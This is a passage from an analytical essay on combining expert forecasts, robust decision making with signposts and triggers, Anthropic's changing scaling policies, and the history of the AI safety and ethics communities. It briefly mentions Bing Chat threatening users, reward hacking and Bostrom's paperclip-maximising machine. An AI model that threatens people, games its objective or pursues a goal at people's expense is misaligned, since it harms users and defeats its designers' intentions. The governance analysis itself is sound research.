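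Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80 per cent of the test questions and scored the results on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights performed better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and Cooke's weights performed better in 42.

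The weights did better because they gave much narrower ranges. On new questions their average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither did badly, and for most purposes the narrower ranges seem worth the lower score. Someone designing a flood barrier might still prefer equal weights, because a range that is too narrow could be disastrous. Cooke co-wrote both comparisons, and both use his scoring formula, but another of his tests is harder to dismiss. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and found that the real experts differed from one another far more than the shuffled ones, so some people are consistently better at judging their own uncertainty.

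Weighting should matter most when a panel includes weak members. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to panels of language models and found that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong but fragile when some were unreliable.

The method is most doubtful where there are no good test questions, because it depends on people who do well on the test also doing well on the questions that matter. This is plausible for food poisoning or volcanoes, where the test can cover similar events. For loss of control of an AI system, an analyst would have to ask about something else, such as how AI systems will score on tests next year, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting those scores carries over.

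### What Tetlock's tournaments added

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that, as a group, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory.

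Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, for which his team recruited thousands of volunteers. The team called the most accurate 2 per cent each year superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a project that includes Tetlock, cites research showing that these people stayed accurate over several years. Using only their forecasts is an extreme form of weighting because, as Colson and Cooke observe, it gives the other 98 per cent of participants no weight.

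The tournaments showed that forecasting skill is real and lasting, and that people without special training in a subject can have it. But most of the questions concerned events within about a year, so forecasters got frequent feedback. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the same people can judge the chance of an unprecedented event decades away.

### Why headcounts mislead

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If 101 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. On average 60.6 judges will be right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the majority is wrong only when the number falls more than two standard deviations below average. If each judge has only a 40 per cent chance of being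 right, the majority's chance falls to about 2 per cent.

Experts' errors are rarely independent. Suppose n experts estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The average of m independent experts would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, which is the number of independent experts whose average would be equally precise:

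m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 experts and r = 0.3, the equivalent number of independent experts is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding 900 more experts of the same kind still leaves it at about 3.3, because it can never exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler had already found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that such upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

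Adding people whose errors have different causes helps far more. If two schools of thought make unrelated errors, and experts' errors within each school correlate at r = 0.3, five experts from each school are together worth about 4.5 independent experts. That is more than 100 experts from a single school would be worth.

For yes-or-no votes the effective number is only a rough guide, and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) cautions that it does not by itself limit how much accuracy a majority vote adds. It matters more whether something can mislead most of the group at once. Suppose that a field's shared assumptions are sound on four questions in five, and each judge is right 70 per cent of the time on those questions. On the rest, a shared assumption is false and each judge is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each judge is then right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 101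 judges is right only about 80 per cent of the time, and adding more judges from that field would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result, and shows that if shared causes never push the judges' chance of being right below even, the majority of a large enough group will still be right.

Correlation between experts' errors also makes their unanimity weaker evidence that they are right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the factors behind their answers have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. Someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell these cases from the ones in which all 14 are right.

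Experts' errors can be correlated without collusion. People who trained in the same few departments learn the same methods and probably share blind spots. Colleagues at one company see the same internal results and have similar reasons to keep quiet about some of them. Researchers who use the same dataset repeat its mistakes. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) adds everyday causes, such as following the same news and websites. Estimating r requires a record of past answers, which panels often lack, so 0.3 is only an illustration. But an official without an estimate of r should not assume that it is zero.

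### Choosing an average

Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 15.2 per cent. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 4.0 per cent. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the fifth root of the product of the five odds, and converts the result back into a probability. A government that had decided to act on any risk above 10 per cent would act if its analysts used the mean, but not if they used either of the other methods.

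The table shows how each average responds when one expert takes a more extreme view.

| | Original estimates | Highest rises from 50% to 90% | Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 15.2% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 6.1% | 1.0% |

The median is a sensible choice if some of the experts may have misread the question or be exaggerating for effect. But it would also discount an expert who had found something the others missed.

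The mean is right if the government thinks that one of the five experts has the correct probability but does not know which one. It also suits decisions about very large losses, because the average of the experts' expected losses equals the mean probability times the loss. But one high answer can dominate the mean. The expert who answered 50 per cent contributes 10 of its 15.2 percentage points.

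The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. It treats the gap between 0.1 and 1 per cent as a tenfold disagreement, while the same gap barely affects the arithmetic mean. It also handles new evidence consistently. If all five experts learn something that should double their odds, the pooled odds double too, whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after they learn it. But if one expert answers zero, the result is zero, whatever the others think. The method therefore works badly with experts who don't distinguish carefully between "very unlikely" and "impossible".

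No pooling rule is best for every purpose, so analysts sometimes need more than one. Murphy and colleagues report medians for most of their questions about AI, but use means when experts divide 100 per cent among several scenarios, because the medians may not add up to 100.

Averaging the end points of experts' ranges can also produce a range that all of them would reject. If one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is a narrow range of 5 to 6. Cooke and colleagues recommend combining the full probability distributions instead, as in the hospital example, even for someone who wants only a single best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across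 570 predictions, averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.46 times as large as combining their distributions with equal weights.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

These methods can summarise opinion, but they do not explain why the experts agree. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that we should treat a consensus as knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, which means ruling out explanations such as shared bias or a common interest. He proposed three conditions. The experts should be socially diverse, for example in their politics or in whether they work for companies or public bodies. Their agreement should appear to rest on several independent lines of evidence. They should also share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms, because otherwise their agreement may be only verbal.

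The ozone scientists of 1988 did well on all three. Chemists at universities, at NASA and at DuPont reached much the same conclusion, and evidence from laboratory chemistry, aircraft and ground stations supported it. The biologists who judged recombinant DNA safe in 1979 had good experiments and common standards but were less diverse, since most of them wanted to do the research.

Diversity helps limit correlated errors but does not remove them. A panel of men and women from ten countries, half of them from industry, could still all rely on one flawed dataset. Miller's requirement for independent evidence therefore seems more important than his requirement for diversity, although outsiders can usually check diversity more easily.

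Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, doubts that scientists should seek consensus. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), Solomon argued that they should all back one theory only if it accounts for all the empirical successes in the field, and that otherwise some of them should keep working on its rivals. Solomon later studied the consensus conferences that the NIH held on medical treatments from 1977 to 2013, and concluded that they usually took place after researchers had settled the question. The conferences therefore did little to create a consensus, though doctors may have learned of one through them.

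Solomon's doubts make Miller's test harder for any deliberately sought consensus to pass, because the wish to agree becomes a rival explanation for the agreement. This is a problem for Bommasani, who wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to build a scientific consensus on AI policy. He acknowledges that AI companies are prominent among the conference's attendees, leaders and funders, but believes that conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Such rules can exclude someone with a direct stake in a question, but they do much less to prevent errors that researchers share because they trained together or depend on the same companies for data.

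Bommasani would at least let a report describe alternative interpretations and points on which only a smaller group agrees. Publishing each expert's estimate and reasons would go further and give readers more information, because they could calculate any average from the five estimates of the disaster but could not recover the estimates from an average alone. The reasons matter as much as the numbers, since they may show whether the expert who said 50 per cent knows something the others do not. In the AI survey by Murphy and colleagues, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the total variation in forecasts, so a median alone would have left out much of what the survey found.

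Experts may be less candid if their names appear beside their answers, so studies that use Cooke's method usually list the participants but print their answers under numbers instead of names. The more serious objection, which worried climate scientists, is that opponents of a policy will quote the dissenters and ignore everyone else. They can do that anyway if a dissenter speaks to the press. A full set of estimates at least shows how many experts dissent and by how much, and lets others check whether their reasons are good.

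## Choosing policy without agreed probabilities, from the 1990s

A minister who has every expert's estimate of the probability of a disaster, ranging from 0.1 to 50 per cent, still has to choose a policy. In the 1990s, analysts at RAND began working from the policies on offer instead of from probabilities, asking what would have to be true for each policy to fail.

The idea grew out of an argument about war games. RAND had detailed combat simulations by the early 1980s, and when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war while the British fleet was still sailing south. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the predictions. In 1993 Steven Bankes of RAND argued in response that even a model that cannot predict can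 show what follows from many different sets of assumptions, and therefore which assumptions a plan depends on.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding a policy that does acceptably well across many plausible futures when nobody can say which of them is likely. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as a cycle of four steps:

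1. Officials and the people affected list their goals, the policies they are considering and the things they do not know.
2. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a policy meets its goals from those in which it fails.
4. Officials compare the policies, revise the weak ones and run the analysis again.

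The participants need to agree only on which futures are plausible enough to be worth testing, not on which is most likely.

RAND used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on pumping 75 per cent more groundwater and using seven times as much recycled water, and it did not account for climate change. RAND simulated the plan up to 2030 in 200 cases. It counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 cases. RAND varied six uncertain factors, but the failures came from three conditions occurring together: less rain, less of it soaking into the aquifers, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water.

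The analysts then kept the same first steps but added a check every five years on the gap between supply and demand, with corrective action if the gap grew too wide. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this version and added some early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25. Doing everything at once would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out. These results come from a model, and RAND was reporting on its own method. Even so, Lempert and colleagues found that the exercise won support from local people who doubted that the climate was changing, which a forecast would probably not have done.

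The method can also reveal an unnoticed assumption on which a conclusion depends. In 2007 Congress was considering renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions, including that one, and found that the guarantee saved money if Congress compensated the uninsured at almost any level above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee, though it is hard to know how much the analysis influenced the decision.

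### Signposts and triggers

Most of the improvement in the California plan came from the five-yearly check. Such a plan, called an adaptive plan, sets out what to do now, which signposts to watch and which actions to take later. A signpost is a measurement that shows whether the plan still suits the conditions, such as the average rate of sea-level rise over ten years. A trigger is the signpost value at which a planned action begins, such as 10 millimetres a year.

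London's flood defences depend on such a plan. The Environment Agency reviews population, property, the state of the defences and sea level rise every five years, and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the first full update brought forward the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050, and the decision on the barrier's future by 10 years, to 2040. The chosen option is due to be in place by 2070, 30 years after the decision.

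AI regulators would have much less time. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous when models score 100 on some scale, and a government needs 18 months to put safeguards in place. If scores double every six months, they will grow eightfold in that time, so the trigger must be set at 12.5. If they double every three months, they will grow 64-fold, and the trigger must be set at about 1.6. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

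A trigger set so low will also fire for many models that would never have caused harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, which draws on the Dutch flood programme, judges signposts by whether they are measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to an institution. Sea level does well on all five criteria, but it is much harder to think of a measure of AI risk that does.

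### An invented example

In this field, regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have achieved. Suppose a government is choosing between waiting, rules that tighten at set triggers, and immediate licensing of the most capable AI models. It considers three futures, in which AI progress is slow, fast but manageable, or fast and hazardous. The table shows an invented payoff for each combination of policy and future, with the regret in brackets.

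| Policy | Slow | Fast and manageable | Fast and hazardous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | −40 (40) | 40 |
| Rules that tighten at triggers | 8 (2) | 7 (0) | −4 (4) | 4 |
| Immediate licensing | 3 (7) | 4 (3) | 0 (0) | 7 |

The rules with triggers are best in only one of the three futures, but they are never far from the best, and their largest regret is smaller than that of either other policy. A government that wanted to limit its largest regret would choose them.

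A government that trusted its probabilities would multiply each policy's payoff in each future by the chance of that future and add up the results. If the chances are 90, 8 and 2 per cent, waiting comes first with an expected value of 8.68, against 7.68 for the triggers and 3.02 for licensing. If they are 85, 10 and 5 per cent, the triggers come first with 7.30, against 7.10 for waiting and 2.95 for licensing. Raising the chance of the hazardous future by three percentage points, with small changes elsewhere, therefore changes the decision, and few people could honestly claim to know that chance so precisely.

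A more useful question is how likely the hazardous future would have to be for each policy to have the highest expected value. If the chance of the fast and manageable future stays at 10 per cent, the triggers rank first whenever the chance of the hazardous one is between about 4.5 and 53 per cent. Of the five experts who put the chance of disaster at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent, the last three should all favour the triggers, even though their estimates differ by up to tenfold. The first two should prefer to wait. Their disagreement with the other three is about whether the chance is above or below 4.5 per cent, which is an easier question than what the chance is.

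This agreement depends on the triggers working. If they fire late and the payoff in the hazardous future falls from −4 to −20, the trigger policy's largest regret rises to 20, and licensing has the smallest maximum regret, at 7. The range of probabilities in which the triggers have the highest expected value shrinks to between about 8 and 19 per cent. None of the five experts' estimates falls inside that range, so three should now prefer to wait and two should prefer licensing. A delay in measurement has removed a compromise that most of the group could have supported, even though nobody's estimate of the danger has changed.

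### The evidence dilemma

The table also shows what the international scientific reports on AI call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI risks before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late. A government loses 7 points if it licenses early and progress turns out to be slow, and 40 if it waits and the hazardous future arrives. Gathering more evidence before choosing may not resolve the dilemma, because evidence about AI is often slow to arrive and may be misleading when it does.

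A good safety record can be very weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been about 39 per cent. Companies also hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

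Politicians and investors have nevertheless asked for evidence first. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should write new rules only once they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that policymakers should adopt highly committal policies only if the evidence of risk met a high standard.

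Casper and colleagues reply that such demands can prevent the evidence from appearing. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part and the United States only one.

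They make a particularly good argument for compulsory documentation. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents can be used against them in court. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure will therefore get the least evidence about the hazards that worry companies most.

Their use of history is weaker. They cite tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change, where industries demanded more proof and the danger turned out to be real. Delay will look like a mistake in any set of cases chosen because the danger was real. With recombinant DNA, by contrast, experiments did not bear out the early fears. The history shows that a demand for evidence may be a delaying tactic, but officials have to judge the demand before they know whether the danger is real.

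Bommasani and a larger group returned to the question in *Science* in July 2025. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty, and wrote that policymakers faced with the evidence dilemma should not remain idle. They recommended testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also supported stronger defences where society is already vulnerable, such as more secure software, which would help however AI develops. The *Science* paper listed its authors' interests, after Casper and colleagues had complained that five of the 2024 article's authors had undisclosed ties to companies.

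The two sides therefore agree on much of what to do first. Suppose that in the example, disclosure rules lower the score by half a point in every future but let the triggers fire on time. The largest regret of the trigger policy would fall from 20 to 4.5, which seems well worth the half-point loss. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that governments need the capacity and resources to act early and then scale up, since information alone will not stop anything.

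Bommasani and colleagues have not settled how much evidence would justify a hard restriction, such as forbidding the release of a model. They treat hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks with only partial evidence, on which experts make very different predictions, and they see the disagreement as a reason to investigate further. But these are also the risks for which acting late could do the most harm. They suggest that future work develop if-then rules, which specify in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about when or whether the evidence will appear could still agree on such a rule. Several AI companies had already tried setting such rules for themselves.

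### Developers' if-then commitments

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model passed a set level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It committed to pause development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

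Some of this worked. In an assessment of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that the commitment led it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and that it activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

The triggers worked less well than the safeguards. Anthropic had hoped to use the evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act too, but the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available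 by the time such trials finish. In the Dutch flood planners' terms, the signpost was measurable but not reliable, timely or convincing.

Williams and Freund point out that a company has a reason not to declare that a threshold has been crossed if doing so would require it to adopt costly safeguards or even stop. A footnote to the commitment also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

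In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that drops the commitment to pause. The new version keeps the existing safeguards but turns many of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that a company that stopped alone would only fall behind less careful rivals. The new version also removes a trigger that would have applied when a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The company now promises regular risk reports and a public list of non-binding safety goals. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it better to admit this than to break them silently. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view, though they feared that other companies would weaken their own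 policies and offer nothing in return.

The policy has continued to change, and Anthropic (2026) lists five versions between February and July. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of its goals, an automated system for finding ways around its own biological weapons filters, almost three months early. This is a real achievement if true, but the company both set the goal and judged the result.

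On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions and values. He said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, ABC News reports. The delay therefore looks like a judgement by management rather than a response to a trigger agreed in advance. It shows that a leading developer can choose to slow down, but outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy and cannot rely on the company to delay again.

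Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but wants legislation to control the pace by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He also suggests that a developer should wait before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself will try 14. The theory of collective action would predict roughly this gap, since a company that waits alone bears the whole burden. A legal threshold would remove that problem, but it would need a better test than the ones that left Anthropic unsure about its own models.

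### Whose futures, and how likely?

Whoever lists the futures has a great deal of power over the answer. Without the hazardous future, waiting has the smallest maximum regret, at 1. The list of policies matters too. Suppose we add a total moratorium that scores −20 in the first two futures and 10 in the hazardous one. Few governments would choose it, because its maximum regret is 30. But it raises the best available score in the hazardous future from 0 to 10, so the regret there rises to 14 for the triggers and 10 for licensing. Licensing now has the smallest maximum regret, although the scores for licensing and the triggers haven't changed.

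Defenders can answer that every analysis leaves things out, and that conventional forecasts do so less openly. The Treasury's assumption about terrorism insurance in effect gave zero probability to every future in which Congress paid. With robust decision making, critics can at least see the list and add to it. This is a fair answer for water planning, where hydrologists know roughly how rain becomes groundwater and can simulate 200 cases, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI affects a society. The futures in an AI analysis are closer to stories, and the payoffs are opinions about how much each outcome matters. Someone who thought the hazardous future ten times worse, at −400 for a government that waited, would prefer the triggers once the chance of that future passed about 0.4 per cent, instead of 4.5 per cent.

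Regret also does not depend on likelihood. If the hazardous future had one chance in a million, a government that chose the triggers to avoid a regret of 40 would give up 2 points if progress was slow, to guard against something that would almost certainly not happen. RAND's analysts often avoid the strict rule for this reason. They count the futures in which a policy's regret stays below some acceptable level, so that one extreme case cannot determine the choice. But this count implicitly depends on likelihood, because an analyst who simulates a larger number of hazardous futures will get a different result. It seems more honest to leave probabilities until the end and report the point at which the decision changes, as with the 4.5 per cent.

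Precaution can also do harm, which an analysis of only a few futures can miss. Suppose we add a fourth future in which AI is safe and enormously useful, for example in medicine. Waiting would yield 30, the triggers 18 and licensing 5. The largest regret of licensing rises from 7 to 25, so it now does worse than even triggers that fire late, whose largest regret is 20. Restrictions can also take tools away from people who need them, as the security specialists complained in June 2026, and a country that holds back its own companies may let others take the lead. One reason Amodei gives for not stopping is the danger that authoritarian states will build the technology first.

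The harm a precaution does depends largely on whether a government can undo it. If licences lapsed once it was clear that progress was slow, the payoff of licensing in that future might rise from 3 to 6. Its largest regret in the original table would then be 4, the same as for triggers that work on time. The NIH could relax its rules on recombinant DNA because biologists had a way to test the hazard. An AI regulator would need a similar test to know when it could safely relax its rules, and would have to write that test into the rules alongside the triggers for tightening them.

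## The expert communities that formed around AI, 2014 to 2022

An AI regulator that needs a test for tightening or relaxing its rules will have to get one from experts, as the NIH got its test from biologists. Between 2014 and 2022, two groups of researchers became the main candidates to advise regulators, usually called the AI safety and AI ethics communities. The safety community feared that future AI systems would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The ethics community studied the harm that existing systems were already doing through bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson assumed the two terms meant much the same thing until he took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the groups "despise each other". *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) takes his remark as a starting point.

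### Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of AI to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. The group that now works on this problem began largely outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom had imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything within reach, including people, to make more of them. The example shows how a very capable system could cause a disaster while pursuing a harmless-looking goal. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience.

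In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers together with people from this group in Puerto Rico. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the meeting a landmark and reports that more than 8,000 people signed the resulting open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Two years later it held a second meeting at Asilomar, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles it produced. Unlike the biologists of 1975, they did not agree to defer any experiments. They also conceded in one principle that there was no consensus on how capable AI might become.

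Meanwhile, the field was developing a technical research programme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed five problems that engineers could study in ordinary machine learning systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. New institutes followed the paper, including Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, also in 2016.

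Much of the money came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where a donation or a career will do the most good. Many of them are also longtermists, who regard protecting the distant future as a moral priority. The largest funder with ties to the movement, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. It is also Transformer's main funder. Dependence on a few donors and hosts made parts of the field fragile. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent heavily on AI safety in 2022 and collapsed with his exchange that November. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after what it called "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university, as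 Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

### Researchers concerned with bias and accountability

The other group focused on systems that companies and governments were already using. Computer scientists held a first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in December 2014, and lawyers and sociologists joined them over the next few years. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016. The AI Now Institute opened in 2017 under Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google.

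Two investigations did much to define the field. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45 per cent of black people as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white people. In 2018 Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

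The company that made the court software replied that its scores were fair, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both sides had their numbers right. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, the software flags 70 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 70 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend. It wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in the first group who will not reoffend, or 30 per cent, but only 60 of the 800 in the second, or 7.5 per cent. Mathematicians soon proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic tool can be fair in both senses, so someone has to make a value judgment about which to choose.

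These researchers had some early effect on policy. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and in 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applications after campaigners called it discriminatory. They also depended on the industry they criticised. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said the company had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. A year later she founded an independent institute funded by charitable foundations.

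The ethics researchers have had two peer-reviewed conferences of their own since 2018. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) observed that AI safety had none, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that this was still true. Safety researchers relied more on workshops, preprints and web forums such as LessWrong.

### A study of the safety community

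In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how the AI safety community had formed. They published their findings in 2024 as *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they started with the FTX Future Fund, then looked at other funders, the websites that recruit people and the books that members had all read. They also interviewed people in the field, some of them for a second study of how researchers work on alignment day to day.

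The Princeton CITP announcement of a talk by Ahmed lists the four places where the team looked:

- Forums and career advice. The website 80,000 Hours recommends causes that are important, tractable and neglected, and lists jobs that serve them, some of them at AI companies.
- Forecasting. Members estimate when AI will match human abilities and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.
- Research. Authors often post work on forums without peer review, and others build on it within days.
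- Prize competitions. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of the risk from AI.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that moral conviction and claims to knowledge reinforce each other in these places. A student who wants to do good reads that AI is the most pressing problem and takes a job in the field. The student may then produce forecasts or papers that make the problem look more pressing, which attracts donors and more students. The Future Fund's prize shows how this can happen even when people try to be open-minded. The fund offered to pay critics generously, but its own staff would decide whether the critics had persuaded them.

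A circle of this kind makes the group's agreement weaker evidence, because people who doubt the danger are less likely to join or stay, but it does not show that the group is wrong. People who care about cancer, for example, become oncologists, and their findings bring in money for more oncologists. Agreement within the ethics community is also weaker evidence, since its members often join because they already care about injustice. Ahmed, who described fears of AI killing everyone as speculative hype, was not neutral either, having worked at the AI Now Institute.

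Ahmed herself found most of her interviewees "very earnest", and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Members of the safety community have answers of their own. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even fast conferences take three months to publish a paper, which in AI is like three years elsewhere. In a 2023 post cited by Transformer, AI professor David Krueger gave reasons why safety researchers outside universities tend not to publish at such conferences, including that they were too busy and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

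Even so, much safety research goes through peer review. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 2,874 papers purely on safety at 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025, almost as many as the 2,959 purely on ethics. Most of the safety papers, however, study how existing systems behave, which reviewers can check. The claims about catastrophe that brought many people into the field are harder to review in any venue.

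### Activism and bargaining power

Ahmed and colleagues used "epistemic community" loosely, to mean a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applied Haas's stricter definition to AI researchers in general, including engineers and campaigners. He then judged their prospects by five conditions from Cross's review: uncertainty, access, timing, cohesion, and whether the field offers respected data and goals that suit existing institutions.

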